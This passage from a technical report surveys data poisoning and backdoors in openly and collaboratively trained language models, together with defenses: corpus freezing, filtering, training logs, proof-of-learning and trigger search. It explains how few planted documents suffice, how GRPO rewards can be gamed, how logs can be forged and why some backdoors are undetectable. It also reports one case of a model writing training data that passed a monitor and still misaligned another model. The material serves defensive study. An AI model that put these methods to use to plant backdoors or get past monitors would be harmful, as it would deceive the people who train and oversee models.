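Carlini and colleagues looked for signs of the domain attack in two datasets and found none. They consider general web crawls harder to protect than either kind of dataset, because crawls have no trusted original to compare against and no moderator who reviews changes. To plant text in a corpus of web pages such as FineWeb-Edu, an attacker can put up pages, wait for the crawler, and hope the pages pass the corpus's quality filters.

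### The 250-document result

Until recently, researchers usually described a poisoning attack by the percentage of the training corpus it required. This made large models look safer because they train on more text, and an attacker would have to plant a billion tokens to make up 0.1% of a trillion-token corpus. Souly and colleagues tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage.

They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained two of the sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions and trained three models for each combination, 72 in all. To teach the gibberish backdoor described earlier, each poisoned document had up to 1,000 characters of real text, followed by the trigger and then several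 hundred randomly chosen tokens.

The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, when the trigger raised the perplexity of the models' text by more than 200, four times the threshold for success. The 13-billion-parameter model had been trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text made no noticeable difference.

Souly and colleagues suggest that two effects offset each other. A larger model trains on more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but it also learns more from each example.

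The language-switching backdoor followed the same pattern. The researchers took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and continued training it on data with different proportions of poisoned examples. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. Packing many into the same batch made each one less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behavior. If so, an assignment rule that scatters the poisoned examples across rounds doesn't hinder the attacker and may help.

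In fine-tuning, the researchers planted a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples again had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed.

Both behaviors planted during pre-training are simple. Souly and colleagues chose them partly because they could measure them without fine-tuning the model first. The figure of 250 documents was measured for one simple behavior, and other behaviors may need many more. Souly and colleagues leave open whether 250 would be enough for something more elaborate, such as an AI agent that takes a harmful action only in certain circumstances. They also did not test whether their pre-training backdoors survive realistic safety training.

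### Two hundred and fifty documents in 1.1 trillion tokens

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens.

| Training text | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600-million-parameter model) | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion tokens (13-billion-parameter model) | 0.00016% |
| 1.1 trillion tokens (the size of Covenant-72B's corpus) | 0.00004% |

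In the last case, one token in 2.6 million is poisoned. If the attacker had to poison 0.1% of the corpus, as in some earlier experiments, it would need to plant about 650,000 documents of the same length.

A Covenant-72B contributor processed about 12 million tokens per round. If the 250 documents had been spread evenly, a planted document would have appeared in about one in 370 accepted updates, or once every 22 rounds (roughly eight hours). It would have made up 0.014% of the text used to compute that update.

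It is uncertain whether 250 documents would have been enough in that run. Covenant-72B had over five times as many parameters as the largest model Souly and colleagues trained, although the number of documents needed hardly changed across a 20-fold range of model sizes in their experiments. A bigger difference is that their models were trained without pseudo-gradients or compression. In Covenant-72B, a planted document would have influenced one step of one contributor's local training. Averaging would then have reduced the effect to about a seventeenth, and compression would have held back the smaller changes for later rounds. This may not matter much, because averaging over a large datacenter batch dilutes a single document in much the same way, but nobody seems to have tested it.

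### When bad data can imitate a bad gradient

*Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, explains that an attacker who can send any gradient is at least as powerful as one who can only alter data, because the first can send the gradient of poisoned data. If bad data can also produce every harmful gradient, a contributor who chooses its own data can pass every recomputation check and still do as much damage as it could by sending a false gradient.

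In a very simple model, a gradient computed honestly on poisoned data can match one that an attacker made up. Suppose the model predicts y as θx, with a loss of ½(θx − y)². The gradient of the loss with respect to θ is x(θx − y). In the earlier example of model replacement, θ was 0.50 and the attacker submitted −0.6. An honest calculation on the single example x = 1, y = 1.1 gives the same value, 0.5 − 1.1 = −0.6.

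Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved a general version. They studied personalized federated learning, in which every user has a model of their own and a shared model stays close to all of them. The argument has three steps:

1. Suppose the attacker's false gradients settle down to a fixed value, and the shared model settles at the attacker's target.
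2. Some fixed personal model would pull on the shared model with almost exactly that gradient.
3. If the attacker labels enough examples according to that personal model, honest training will recover it, and the shared model will end up as close to the target as the attacker likes.

The proof requires a convex loss, roughly one shaped like a single bowl. It also requires that a user who supplies enough consistent data can always get the personal model the data describe. The theorem covers only attacks that converge, so it doesn't cover an attacker who keeps changing direction in response to what others send.

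Even where the theorem applies, the poisoned data may be easy to spot. For linear regression, Farhadkhani and colleagues show that a single example can move the shared model to any target, but its values must grow with the number of users, so simple outlier checks could catch it. The attacker can avoid extreme values by using many ordinary-looking examples instead, but the number needed grows with the square of the number of users.

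Deep neural networks generally fall outside the theorem. Swapping two neurons changes the parameters without changing what the network computes, so data can't single out one set of parameters. Farhadkhani and colleagues say the result essentially applies to the last layer if all the others are fixed and the attacker can construct inputs with any internal representation it needs. They successfully attacked the last layer of an image classifier this way.

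In a language model, the gradient at each position with respect to the score of the correct next token is the model's probability for that token minus 1, so it can't go below −1. An attacker therefore can't get a gradient a thousand times the normal size by choosing strange text, though it could by multiplying its update. Someone who poisons a public corpus must also write the text without knowing the model's future parameters.

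These limits hinder disruption much more than backdoors. To disrupt training through data, an attacker has to make the planted text outweigh ordinary text in the average loss, which takes a large share of the corpus. To plant a backdoor, the attacker needs the gradient of triggered examples, which documents containing the trigger produce directly.

### Runs in which contributors write the data

In shared reinforcement learning, contributors supply the training data themselves. The attacks in *Hail to the Thief* exploit a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares a group of answers to the same question. Each answer has a reward r, usually 1 if its format and final result are correct and 0 if not. Each participant then computes

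advantage = (r − average reward of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the rewards)

and makes every token of an answer more likely if the advantage is positive, or less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a group has twelve answers. An attacker wrote three, which are correct but contain a planted phrase, and three of the nine honest answers are also correct. Half the answers then have a reward of 1, so the average reward is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.5, and every correct answer has an advantage of +1. The attacker wrote a quarter of the answers but half of those that the training reinforces. Honest participants therefore train their models to produce the phrase, even though they compute their updates correctly.

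The attacks described earlier reached success rates of up to 100% within 50 iterations on models with 1.5 billion parameters. The experimenters also trained code-writing models to import a software library that an attacker could own, and the models did so in more than half their answers. An attacker could keep the library harmless until people were using the model.

How organizers assign questions affects how well an attack works when few participants are malicious. A planted phrase failed to spread at very low malicious shares when all participants answered the same questions. The attack that taught models 2 + 2 = 5 lost little of its effect at lower shares when each participant chose its own questions, because the attacker wrote every answer to the questions it chose. Keeping the correct answers secret did not help, since attackers could estimate them by generating several solutions and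 taking the most common result.

The experimenters tried two defenses. One assumes that all participants hold the same model. The receiver runs each answer through that model and rejects the answer if any token is not among the 50 most likely at that point. This stopped the planted phrase and the malicious library. It missed the false sum, probably because a model learning arithmetic assigns "5" a fairly high probability after "2 + 2 =".

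The other defense uses a separate language model to judge whether an answer is correct and free of malicious content, and gives rejected answers no reward. The table shows how often different judges accepted answers.

| Judge | Answers with the false sum | Answers with the planted phrase | Good honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 7.4% | 38% | 83% |
| 14 billion parameters | 1.5% | 3.8% | 75% |
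| 14 billion parameters, verdict without reasoning | 19% | 86% | 95% |
| 32 billion parameters | 1.2% | 37% | 96% |

The largest judge often ignored the planted phrase as irrelevant to the problem. The 14-billion-parameter judge caught nearly all poisoned answers of both kinds but also rejected a quarter of the good honest answers. In training, it kept out the phrase and the library completely, but the false sum spread until about iteration 50, after which the honest models unlearned it.

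The experimenters conclude that the defenses stop every attack except the one that makes answers needlessly long, because a long correct answer from an attacker looks the same as one from an honest volunteer. A length limit would reduce this problem. But none of the attackers tried to deceive the judge, and answers written to do so might get past the defenses more often.

Recomputation can catch planted text when the training data is supposed to be answers written by the model. If everyone has the same model, the random seeds are public and the arithmetic is exactly reproducible, another participant can regenerate an answer and reject anything the model did not write. This doesn't work for a poisoned corpus, because the planted text is part of the input that recomputation takes as given.

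### Freezing the corpus and recording its sources

Organizers can prevent later changes by storing a complete copy of the corpus before the run and publishing a hash of every document. Carlini and colleagues recommend hashes for datasets that are lists of web addresses, and six of the ten datasets they studied have adopted them. Harmless changes also fail the check, however. Of 3.3 million pictures in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A run that hosts its own copy, as Covenant-72B did, avoids this loss.

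With a public list of the hashes, contributors could also check whether the organizers were giving everyone the same text. But any planted documents already in the data would be hashed along with the rest, so freezing the dataset protects only against poisoned text that arrives later.

Waiting before freezing a dataset can leave time to remove some of the poisoned data already in it. According to Carlini and colleagues, holding a Wikipedia snapshot for one day and then applying trusted editors' corrections would remove 90% of vandalism, up from 50% with a five-minute wait. Copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 89.5% of them from a malicious edit timed to the snapshot, if the attacker doesn't keep restoring it. Neither measure works well for web pages that nobody moderates, or for edits that look correct to human readers.

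Organizers can use source records, which list each document's address and download date, to remove everything from a site that turns out to be malicious. They could also limit how many documents come from any one site. With a limit of ten, an attacker would need 25 sites to place 250 documents, which would cost $250 at $10 per domain. The limit would stop only careless attackers, and it would exclude much good text from large sites.

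Records are also little help in judging motives. Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that models should train only on data cryptographically signed by a known source, but warn that even signed data deserve limited trust, since real people and companies have reasons to promote their own views or products. An expired domain's name may also still look respectable after an attacker buys it.

### Filtering and deduplication

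Deduplication removes identical or nearly identical documents. It would stop an attacker who posted one page 250 times, but the documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues had different openings and different gibberish, and shared little except the trigger. Searching for strings that recur in otherwise unrelated documents might find the trigger, but names, slogans and bits of website code also recur this way, and a trigger made of ordinary words would not stand out.

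A filter that removes improbable text should catch most of those documents, since hundreds of random tokens are unlike anything else in a well-prepared corpus. Souly and colleagues did not test such a filter, because they put the poison directly into the training data. It would be much less useful against the language-switching backdoor, where the text after the trigger is normal German.

A filter doesn't have to be very precise if organizers delete whatever it flags. Suppose a corpus has a billion documents, 250 of them planted, and a filter flags 90% of the planted ones and 0.1% of the rest. Deleting the flagged documents removes a million legitimate ones, which the run can easily spare, and leaves 25 planted ones, well below the 100 that failed to produce a backdoor. Reviewing the flagged documents by hand to identify the attack would be hopeless, because only about one in 4,400 would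 be malicious. An attacker who expects the filtering can plant 2,500 documents so that 250 remain after it.

Filters that check only the answers for harmful content can miss poisoned examples. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) fine-tuned models on mostly ordinary data with about 50 poisoned examples, each a harmful question ending in a trigger word and answered only with "Sure." The fine-tuned Llama models then often gave harmful answers to new questions with the trigger, at rates up to about 80%, while GPT-3.5 mostly replied "Sure" and stopped. A filter that also checked the questions would have had more evidence that the examples were harmful.

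Screening can fail more generally. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues found that a language model that could practice against a data monitor eventually wrote training data that passed the monitor and still made another model misaligned.

Better filters are possible. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes one that uses predictions of how training data will change a model's behavior. In UltraChat, a public set of chatbot conversations, the filter found harmful examples that OpenAI's fine-tuning filter had let through. But it was used to find data that make a model misbehave in general, which is probably easier than finding data that make it misbehave only after a secret string appears.

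### Data that is harmless until mixed

Organizers might test a suspicious batch of text by training a small model on it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show that this can give false reassurance. They told a language model to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. Its answers contained only numbers. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 similar lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned copy answered in German 72% of the time if the question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

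Extra training did not explain the difference, because training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German. Clarke and colleagues think the clean lists supply a contrast. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so the model has no way to tell which one goes with German, and it is easier for training to attach German to the task. The clean lists have the task without the German, which leaves the name as the explanation. The researchers express this in a simple regression model, where the share of the behavior that appears after the trigger is

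L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qN))

P is the number of poisoned examples, N is the number of clean ones, and q measures how similar the two kinds are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to attach the behavior to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises L to 76% if they are of the same kind as the poisoned ones, but has no effect if they are unrelated.

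The effect also appeared with data that a person could inspect. After fine-tuning on outdated bird names, a model wrote as if it lived in the 19th century in 8% of its answers to the user Michael. That share rose to 72% when the researchers added current bird names for other users to the training data.

In these experiments, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned small models and did not test pre-training. The German backdoor also needed about 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones, a far larger share than in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The result is most relevant to the fine-tuning that follows an open run, especially if volunteers supply the examples. A volunteer's batch could pass a test on its own but become harmful when the organizers combine it with similar data from other volunteers.

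If someone later discovers the trigger, they may be able to trace the behavior to particular documents. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that attribution methods, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a behavior, can find the examples that make a model misaligned. The most influential examples vary from model to model, so the organizers would have to run the analysis on their own model.

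Removing the poisoned documents from the corpus would not remove the backdoor from the model. Organizers could use a training log to find when the run used each document, but returning to a checkpoint from before the first one would preserve almost none of the training. This is because, with 250 documents spread evenly through a run like Covenant-72B, the first would typically have been used within the first day.

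## Proof-of-learning and training logs

A training log records the checkpoints, data order, random seeds and updates so that other people can replay the training. Live checks can catch a cheat only during the run, but with a log, anyone can repeat a suspicious part of the training months later, when they may know better what to look for.

### The original scheme

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed such a log for two purposes. Someone whose model had been stolen could use it to prove who trained the model, and an owner who hands out training to strangers could use it to check their work.

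The trainer records the model's parameters every k steps, the examples in each batch, a signature of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. The verifier first tests whether the starting parameters look random, because a thief could otherwise present the stolen model as a lucky start. The verifier then loads a logged checkpoint, repeats the next k steps on the recorded data, and accepts the stretch if

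‖replayed checkpoint − logged checkpoint‖ ≤ δ

The tolerance δ allows for rounding differences between machines. Jia and colleagues showed why the stretches must be short. They trained an image classifier for 78,000 steps, then repeated the training with the same start and data order. The error was about 0.1% of the distance between two independently trained models when they repeated one step at a time, each time from a logged checkpoint, and 95.5% of that distance when they repeated the whole run without restarting from checkpoints.

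To save work, the verifier replays only the few stretches of each pass through the data in which the parameters moved furthest. This catches a thief who trains a new model briefly and then splices the stolen one onto the end of the log, because the splice creates one very large jump among thousands of small steps. In the tests, checking one randomly chosen step per pass would have had a 1 in 390 chance of finding the splice.

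### Why ruling out tampering is harder

Jia and colleagues consider a forged log successful only if forging it takes less work than honest training. That standard suits a thief, who wants to avoid the work, but someone planting a backdoor may be willing to do as much work as honest training requires, or more. Choi and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard for their proofs of training data, which must hold against anyone with a feasible amount of computing power.

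The tolerance is also a bigger problem when the attacker wants to alter the model. Each replay starts from a logged checkpoint, so the verifier measures only the deviation within one stretch and can miss small shifts that add up over many stretches. Checking the largest movements doesn't help, since a backdoor can be built from many small ones.

The logged data may also be false. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how a forger can replace training examples with others that produce almost the same updates. A log could therefore pass verification within the allowed tolerance while listing clean data for a model trained on other data.

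### Attacks and repairs

*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed forging logs with specially altered training data. In one version, the altered data would turn a briefly trained model into the stolen one in a single training step. In another, the forger would invent closely spaced checkpoints and alter the data so that replaying the training hardly changes the model's weights.

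In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang, Jia and colleagues, a team that included all seven inventors of proof-of-learning, couldn't make the first version of the attack work. A picture in their tests had 3,072 values and a model update had 270,000, so altering pictures could produce only a tiny fraction of the possible updates. The second version worked only with long stretches of training and a loose tolerance, and the verifier controls both.

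They then broke the scheme with less computation. One attack also used closely spaced false checkpoints, but it chose settings under which training barely changes the model's weights, so it needed no altered data. Every gap between checkpoints was smaller than the verifier's tolerance, so the forged log passed even when the verifier replayed all of it. In the other attack, the forger computed a few large updates properly in each pass through the data and invented the rest. A verifier who replayed the five largest updates always picked the proper ones. Jia and colleagues had foreseen this weakness and suggested checking some random stretches as well.

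A relative tolerance stops the false checkpoints by requiring the difference between the logged and replayed models to be smaller than the distance either one moved. Suppose δ is 0.008, the logged model moves by 0.001, and the replayed model moves by almost nothing. The difference of 0.001 is within δ, but it fails the relative test because it is much larger than the replayed movement. Fang and colleagues found that this test defeated every attack known at the time, though they couldn't prove that it would defeat new ones.

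Stronger commitments also help. If the trainer has to publish hashes of the data and a timestamped signature of the log before the verifier picks which stretches to check, a forger can't invent data for those stretches afterwards. Choi and colleagues' rule, which derives the seed from the data, also stops the trainer from choosing the starting parameters and data order.

Exact replay removes the tolerance, so an invented checkpoint fails unless every bit matches. It also lets the trainer and an auditor compare hashes instead of full checkpoints. Srivastava and colleagues estimate that checking every step with a low error rate would take more than 140 times as much storage under the original scheme as under theirs.

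Exact replay checks only the stretches of training that someone replays. Fang and colleagues consider it an open problem to find a small set of stretches whose correctness would guarantee the rest, and concluded that nobody could yet prove proof-of-learning secure. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed security against forgers and use at large scale as unsolved. Work continued in 2026 with Su and colleagues' tolerance method and *SciCheck*, another framework for verifying training. Where honest machines can't reproduce each other's results bit for bit, there is still no general proof that an attacker can't hide changes within the tolerance.

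### Other ways to check a training history

The memorization test by Choi and colleagues also exposes some forged logs. A log spliced from two runs fails because the second model hasn't memorized the data from before the splice. Checkpoints made by blending two models also fail. Testing 1% of the data adds about 1.3% to the computation of the original run, not counting any parts of the run the verifier replays. But the test can miss slight edits to the parameters and small amounts of added data.

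Cryptographic proofs of training let a checker verify the work without replaying it or allowing a tolerance. The trainer produces a short file that anyone can check, and producing a valid file for an incorrect calculation is infeasible. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called Kaizen that does this without revealing the model or the data. For an image network with 10 million parameters, the proof was 1.36 megabytes regardless of how long the training ran, and it took 103 milliseconds to check. Producing it took 22 minutes for each training step of 16 images.

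At that speed, proving 78,000 steps would take more than three years. If proving time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters, proving one step for a model the size of Covenant-72B would take 110 days.

*zkDL* (2023) reports less than a second per step for another network with 10 million parameters, although *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) puts the time at tens of seconds. Kaizen also combines the proofs of all the steps into one, so the times aren't directly comparable. An open run has little need for secrecy, but a newcomer who could check the whole history in a tenth of a second wouldn't have to trust whoever supplied the checkpoint.

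*PoTS* ("proof of training steps") has an auditor repeat every training step but update only the model's last layers. In a single step, these layers change by the same amount whether or not the earlier ones are updated too, so the auditor can compare them directly. The check took as little as a third of the time needed for a training step.

The tests involved fine-tuning four small language models. When a dishonest trainer poisoned 10% of a batch, the last layer visibly deviated in three of them. In the fourth, the last layer visibly deviated only when 50% was poisoned, but the auditor could detect lower rates by also checking a few earlier layers.

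The experiments covered poisoned batches and hidden extra steps, but not direct edits to the layers that the auditor skips. Someone who changed only those layers would apparently pass. The check also became less accurate when it covered several steps at once, which would be a problem for Covenant-72B, where each round had 30 steps.

| Method | Largest model tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning (Jia and colleagues) | ResNet-50, about 23 million parameters | Stored checkpoints, plus replay of selected stretches |
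| Proof of training data (Choi and colleagues) | 1 billion parameters for memorization, 124 million for simulated attacks | 1.3% of training, plus any replay |
| Kaizen | 10 million parameters | 22 minutes per step of 16 pictures |
| *zkDL* | 10 million parameters | Under a second per step of 64 examples |
| *PoTS* | 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuning only | As little as a third of a training step, for every step checked |

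### A log for an open run

Parts of these schemes can be combined into a log for a model that many strangers train together, although none of the schemes was designed for that. Before the run starts, the organizers would publish the code, the settings, the starting seed and a hash of every document in the corpus.

In each round, they would add the random value used to assign the data, every contributor's signed update, the validators' scores, the list of accepted updates with their weights, and a hash of the new shared model. They wouldn't need to store the new model, because anyone could recompute it from the previous one and the accepted updates. Keeping the rejected updates would let outsiders check whether a dishonest validator had excluded honest work.

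Each round's record would also contain the hash of the previous record. Changing an old entry would then change every later hash, and anyone who had saved a recent one would notice. The organizers should publish the latest hash somewhere they don't control.

Covenant-72B can be used to estimate how much storage training logs need. It was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens at about 200 million per round, or roughly 5,500 rounds. Each compressed update takes about 2 gigabytes, and a full copy of the model at 32-bit precision takes 288 gigabytes.

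| Record | Storage for 5,500 rounds |
|---|---|
| Hashes, signatures, seeds and scores (500 bytes per update) | 70 megabytes |
| Corpus, at 4 bytes per token | 4.4 terabytes |
| Accepted updates, 16.9 per round | 183 terabytes |
| Rejected updates, 7.5 per round | 81 terabytes |
| Shared model, every 100 rounds | 16 terabytes |
| Contributors' private state, every 100 rounds | 800 terabytes |

One copy of everything except the last row would fit on ten 30-terabyte hard drives. Saving the private state every round would take about 80 petabytes. This state consists of optimizer values and compression leftovers, and takes up to 864 gigabytes per contributor.

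If contributors save their private state every 100 rounds and publish only a hash in between, a verifier has to replay training from the last saved copy. Reaching a given round then takes about 50 rounds of replay on average, or 17 hours. The organizers could avoid this by having contributors discard their private state after every round, but that would probably slow learning.

No open run described so far appears to have published a complete log of this kind. Crowd-v1's page covers only the untrained model. Templar-1B and Covenant-72B let participants read one another's updates, and Templar-1B also kept each round's combined update.

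Such records can be enough to rebuild the shared model if someone keeps them. Repeating a contributor's calculation also requires the private state and the exact training script.

A better example is Pythia, a family of language models that the research group EleutherAI trained centrally. Choi and colleagues could test their method on it because EleutherAI had published intermediate checkpoints and the exact order of the training data.

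### What a perfect log establishes

Suppose the log is complete, all arithmetic is exactly reproducible, and someone has confirmed the following:

1. The published code and seed produce the logged starting model.
2. Repeating each accepted contributor's calculation, from the logged model, private state, data and seed, gives exactly the logged update.
3. Applying the published rules for acceptance and averaging gives the next logged model in every round.
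4. The last logged model is identical to the released file.

The first premise establishes that the starting model is correct. The second and third establish the same for the model after each round in turn. Together with the fourth, they imply that the released weights are exactly what this code computes from this data in this order. What the contributors did on their machines doesn't matter, because any cheating that left every bit unchanged had no effect on the model.

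None of the four premises requires the data or the code to be clean. All four would still be true if the corpus contained 250 planted documents. If the training script quietly added examples containing a backdoor trigger to some batches, it would do so in every replay, and the results would match. Someone still has to inspect the data and the code.

The conclusion also doesn't cover changes after the last logged round. If the organizers fine-tune the model before releasing it, the fourth premise is false unless the log includes the fine-tuning.

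Fully confirming the second premise requires repeating the whole run, about 93,000 contributor rounds of 20 minutes each. This would take three and a half years on one machine of the kind Covenant-72B required, though volunteers could divide the work. Replaying a random sample would be faster, but it could miss an attacker, as live spot checks can.

### Tracing a backdoor to its round

Suppose users discover a backdoor after a 5,500-round run and know the trigger. The organizers have 55 checkpoints, one for every 100 rounds, and count the backdoor as present if it works on at least half of the triggered inputs. It is absent from the random starting model and present in the finished one, so they test the checkpoint nearest the middle and keep halving the interval. The success rates here are invented:

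| Checkpoint tested | Attack success rate | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|
| Round 2,700 | 0% | 2,700–5,500 |
| Round 4,100 | 96% | 2,700–4,100 |
| Round 3,400 | 90% | 2,700–3,400 |
| Round 3,000 | 2% | 3,000–3,400 |
| Round 3,200 | 71% | 3,000–3,200 |
| Round 3,100 | 12% | 3,100–3,200 |

Six tests show that the rate passed 50% between rounds 3,100 and 3,200. It was already rising at round 3,100, so the backdoor probably grew over many rounds, and the organizers should examine all the rounds from 3,000 to 3,200. They could find the exact round in which the rate passed 50% by rebuilding the model for the rounds between 3,100 and 3,200 and running seven more tests, but that round may be no more important than the others.

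Those 200 rounds contain about 3,400 accepted updates, which one machine would need 47 days to replay. Now that the organizers know the trigger, they can narrow the search with a variation on Gauntlet's loss score:

trigger score = L(θ) − L(θ − βΔ)

Here L is the loss on examples in which the trigger precedes the hidden behavior, θ is the shared model at the start of the round, and Δ is one contributor's update. A positive score means the update made the hidden behavior more likely. If the trigger is a secret string, honest updates should score above and below zero about equally often. Suppose one contributor, C, took part in 180 of the rounds and scored above zero in 170 of those.

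The organizers load C's private state from round 3,000 and replay C's work from there. If their result first differs from the logged update in round 3,012, they find the deviation after about four hours of computing. Someone else should repeat the calculation, because a faulty machine can also cause a mismatch.

If every replayed round matches, C did the assigned work, and the organizers should look for the source in C's data and the training code. If the corpus is poisoned, though, high scores should usually come from different contributors in different rounds, because the planted documents appear in different shards.

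The halving search assumes that a backdoor stays once it appears. In the model by Seddik and colleagues, a backdoor can fade during honest training and return when attackers get more turns. The search would then find one of the several times the backdoor emerged, perhaps not the first. Testing all 55 checkpoints avoids most of this problem and takes little compute compared with replaying even a few days of training.

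A backdoor may also start working long after an attacker began planting it. A model can't insert a subtle flaw into a program before it can write programs, so the backdoor's success rate might stay at zero for thousands of rounds. Measuring the loss on triggered examples could reveal the change earlier. If planted documents are scattered through the whole corpus, there may be no short suspicious period to find, and every replayed training step will match the log.

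The search can also end with a contributor whom nobody can identify, because a signature shows only which cryptographic key approved an update.

Finding the responsible updates doesn't remove their effect. Returning to round 3,000 in the example would discard 45% of the run. The organizers could instead recalculate the later models without C's updates, which would need no new training. But the other contributors computed their updates on models that contained C's work, so the result would differ from an honest run and might still contain part of the backdoor.

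## Looking for a backdoor in the released model

Most people who use a model from an open run will only download the weights. An auditor working for them has to judge whether the model contains a backdoor, without knowing the trigger or the behavior it causes.

### Counting the possible triggers

The direct approach is to try triggers until one works. Covenant-72B has a vocabulary of 262,208 tokens, so there are 262,208ⁿ possible triggers of n tokens. The table assumes 1,000 tests per second, a generous rate for one machine with eight B200 GPUs.

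| Tokens in the trigger | Possible triggers | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,208 | 4 minutes |
| 2 | 69 billion | 2.2 years |
| 3 | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 570,000 years |
| 5 | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 39 quadrillion years |

A real search would take longer because a trigger may work only with certain requests. To find a backdoor that weakens code, the auditor has to try each candidate trigger with a programming task and then check the resulting code for flaws.

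An auditor can find very short triggers by trying every candidate. Tan and colleagues used single words, such as "make" and "xylophone," at the end of harmful questions. Adding each word in a dictionary to the end of a few such questions would probably reveal these triggers within an hour.

Some longer triggers are easier to find than the table suggests, because a model may respond to only part of one. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested random selections of tokens from a five-token trigger. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. A model with 8 billion parameters also responded often, especially to three or more of the tokens, while a third model was less sensitive. If any three of the five tokens worked in their original order, there would be ten working combinations, but finding the first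 by trying three-token strings would still take about 50,000 years on average.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words unrelated to the planted trigger could also draw harmful answers from backdoored models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. But Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger.

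A trigger also doesn't have to be a single string. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites one attack whose trigger consists of small pieces scattered through a conversation, so no list of short strings would contain it.

An auditor with the weights can search for a trigger instead of guessing. Trigger inversion works backward from an output to an input that would produce it, often by following gradients. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that this can work for classifiers with few possible outputs but is difficult with the large vocabularies of language models. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes attempts to reconstruct triggers defined by their meaning, such as "the year is 2028," which succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. The methods also started from the hidden behavior, which an auditor may not know.

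### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under certain standard cryptographic assumptions, no feasible test can detect some backdoors. One theorem covers an auditor who can only query the model, and another covers an auditor who also has the weights.

The theorem about queries assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Under that assumption, an attacker can add a backdoor to the output of any procedure for training a classifier, and no efficient auditor can detect it by submitting inputs and looking at the answers. ("Efficient" means that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.)

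The construction uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key. The attacker adds a component to the classifier to check whether one part of the input is a valid signature of another part. If it is, the classifier gives the attacker's chosen answer. Otherwise it works normally.

The weights don't help the auditor find a trigger, because they contain the public key but not the private one. The auditor might still notice that the network contains a signature checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues made no effort to hide. Examples of working triggers don't help anyone make new ones, so blocking known triggers wouldn't stop new ones.

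The theorem about weights covers a much narrower kind of model, a classifier with one hidden layer:

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))

Here x is the input and ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is its inner product with the vector gᵢ. An honest trainer draws the vectors gᵢ and the numbers bᵢ at random and trains only the output weights wᵢ.

A cosine changes sign when its argument shifts by half a turn. The attacker therefore draws vectors gᵢ that look random but have a hidden pattern. Because of this pattern, adding a secret key to any input shifts every cosine's argument by almost exactly half a turn, ignoring whole turns. Suppose three units contribute 0.5, −0.2 and 0.4, giving a total of 0.7 and the answer "yes." With the key added, they contribute −0.5, 0.2 and −0.4, and the answer becomes "no."

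Telling these vectors from truly random ones is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that much new cryptography depends on. If those problems are hard, no efficient auditor can tell the backdoored classifier from a clean one, even with all the weights and the training data. The trigger is less secure than a signature, though, because anyone who sees the same input with and without the key can subtract one from the other to recover the key, then use it on any other input.

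Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for another kind of network with one hidden layer, but neither proof covers a large language model. Training a language model changes all its layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor planted in the random starting values would survive this training.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the result about weights to any training method that ends with obfuscation, and applies it to language models. Obfuscation rewrites a program to make its workings unintelligible without changing its outputs. The proof compares an obfuscated model that has a backdoor with one that doesn't, but an open run normally releases ordinary weights, so an obfuscated model would look suspicious either way.

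### What a contributor could build

The attackers in these proofs have more control than a contributor to an open run, where the organizers set the architecture and starting values. One attacker rebuilds the classifier around a signature checker, and another chooses the classifier's random starting values. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest having several parties draw the random numbers jointly, as BTARD's contributors do to choose their validators.

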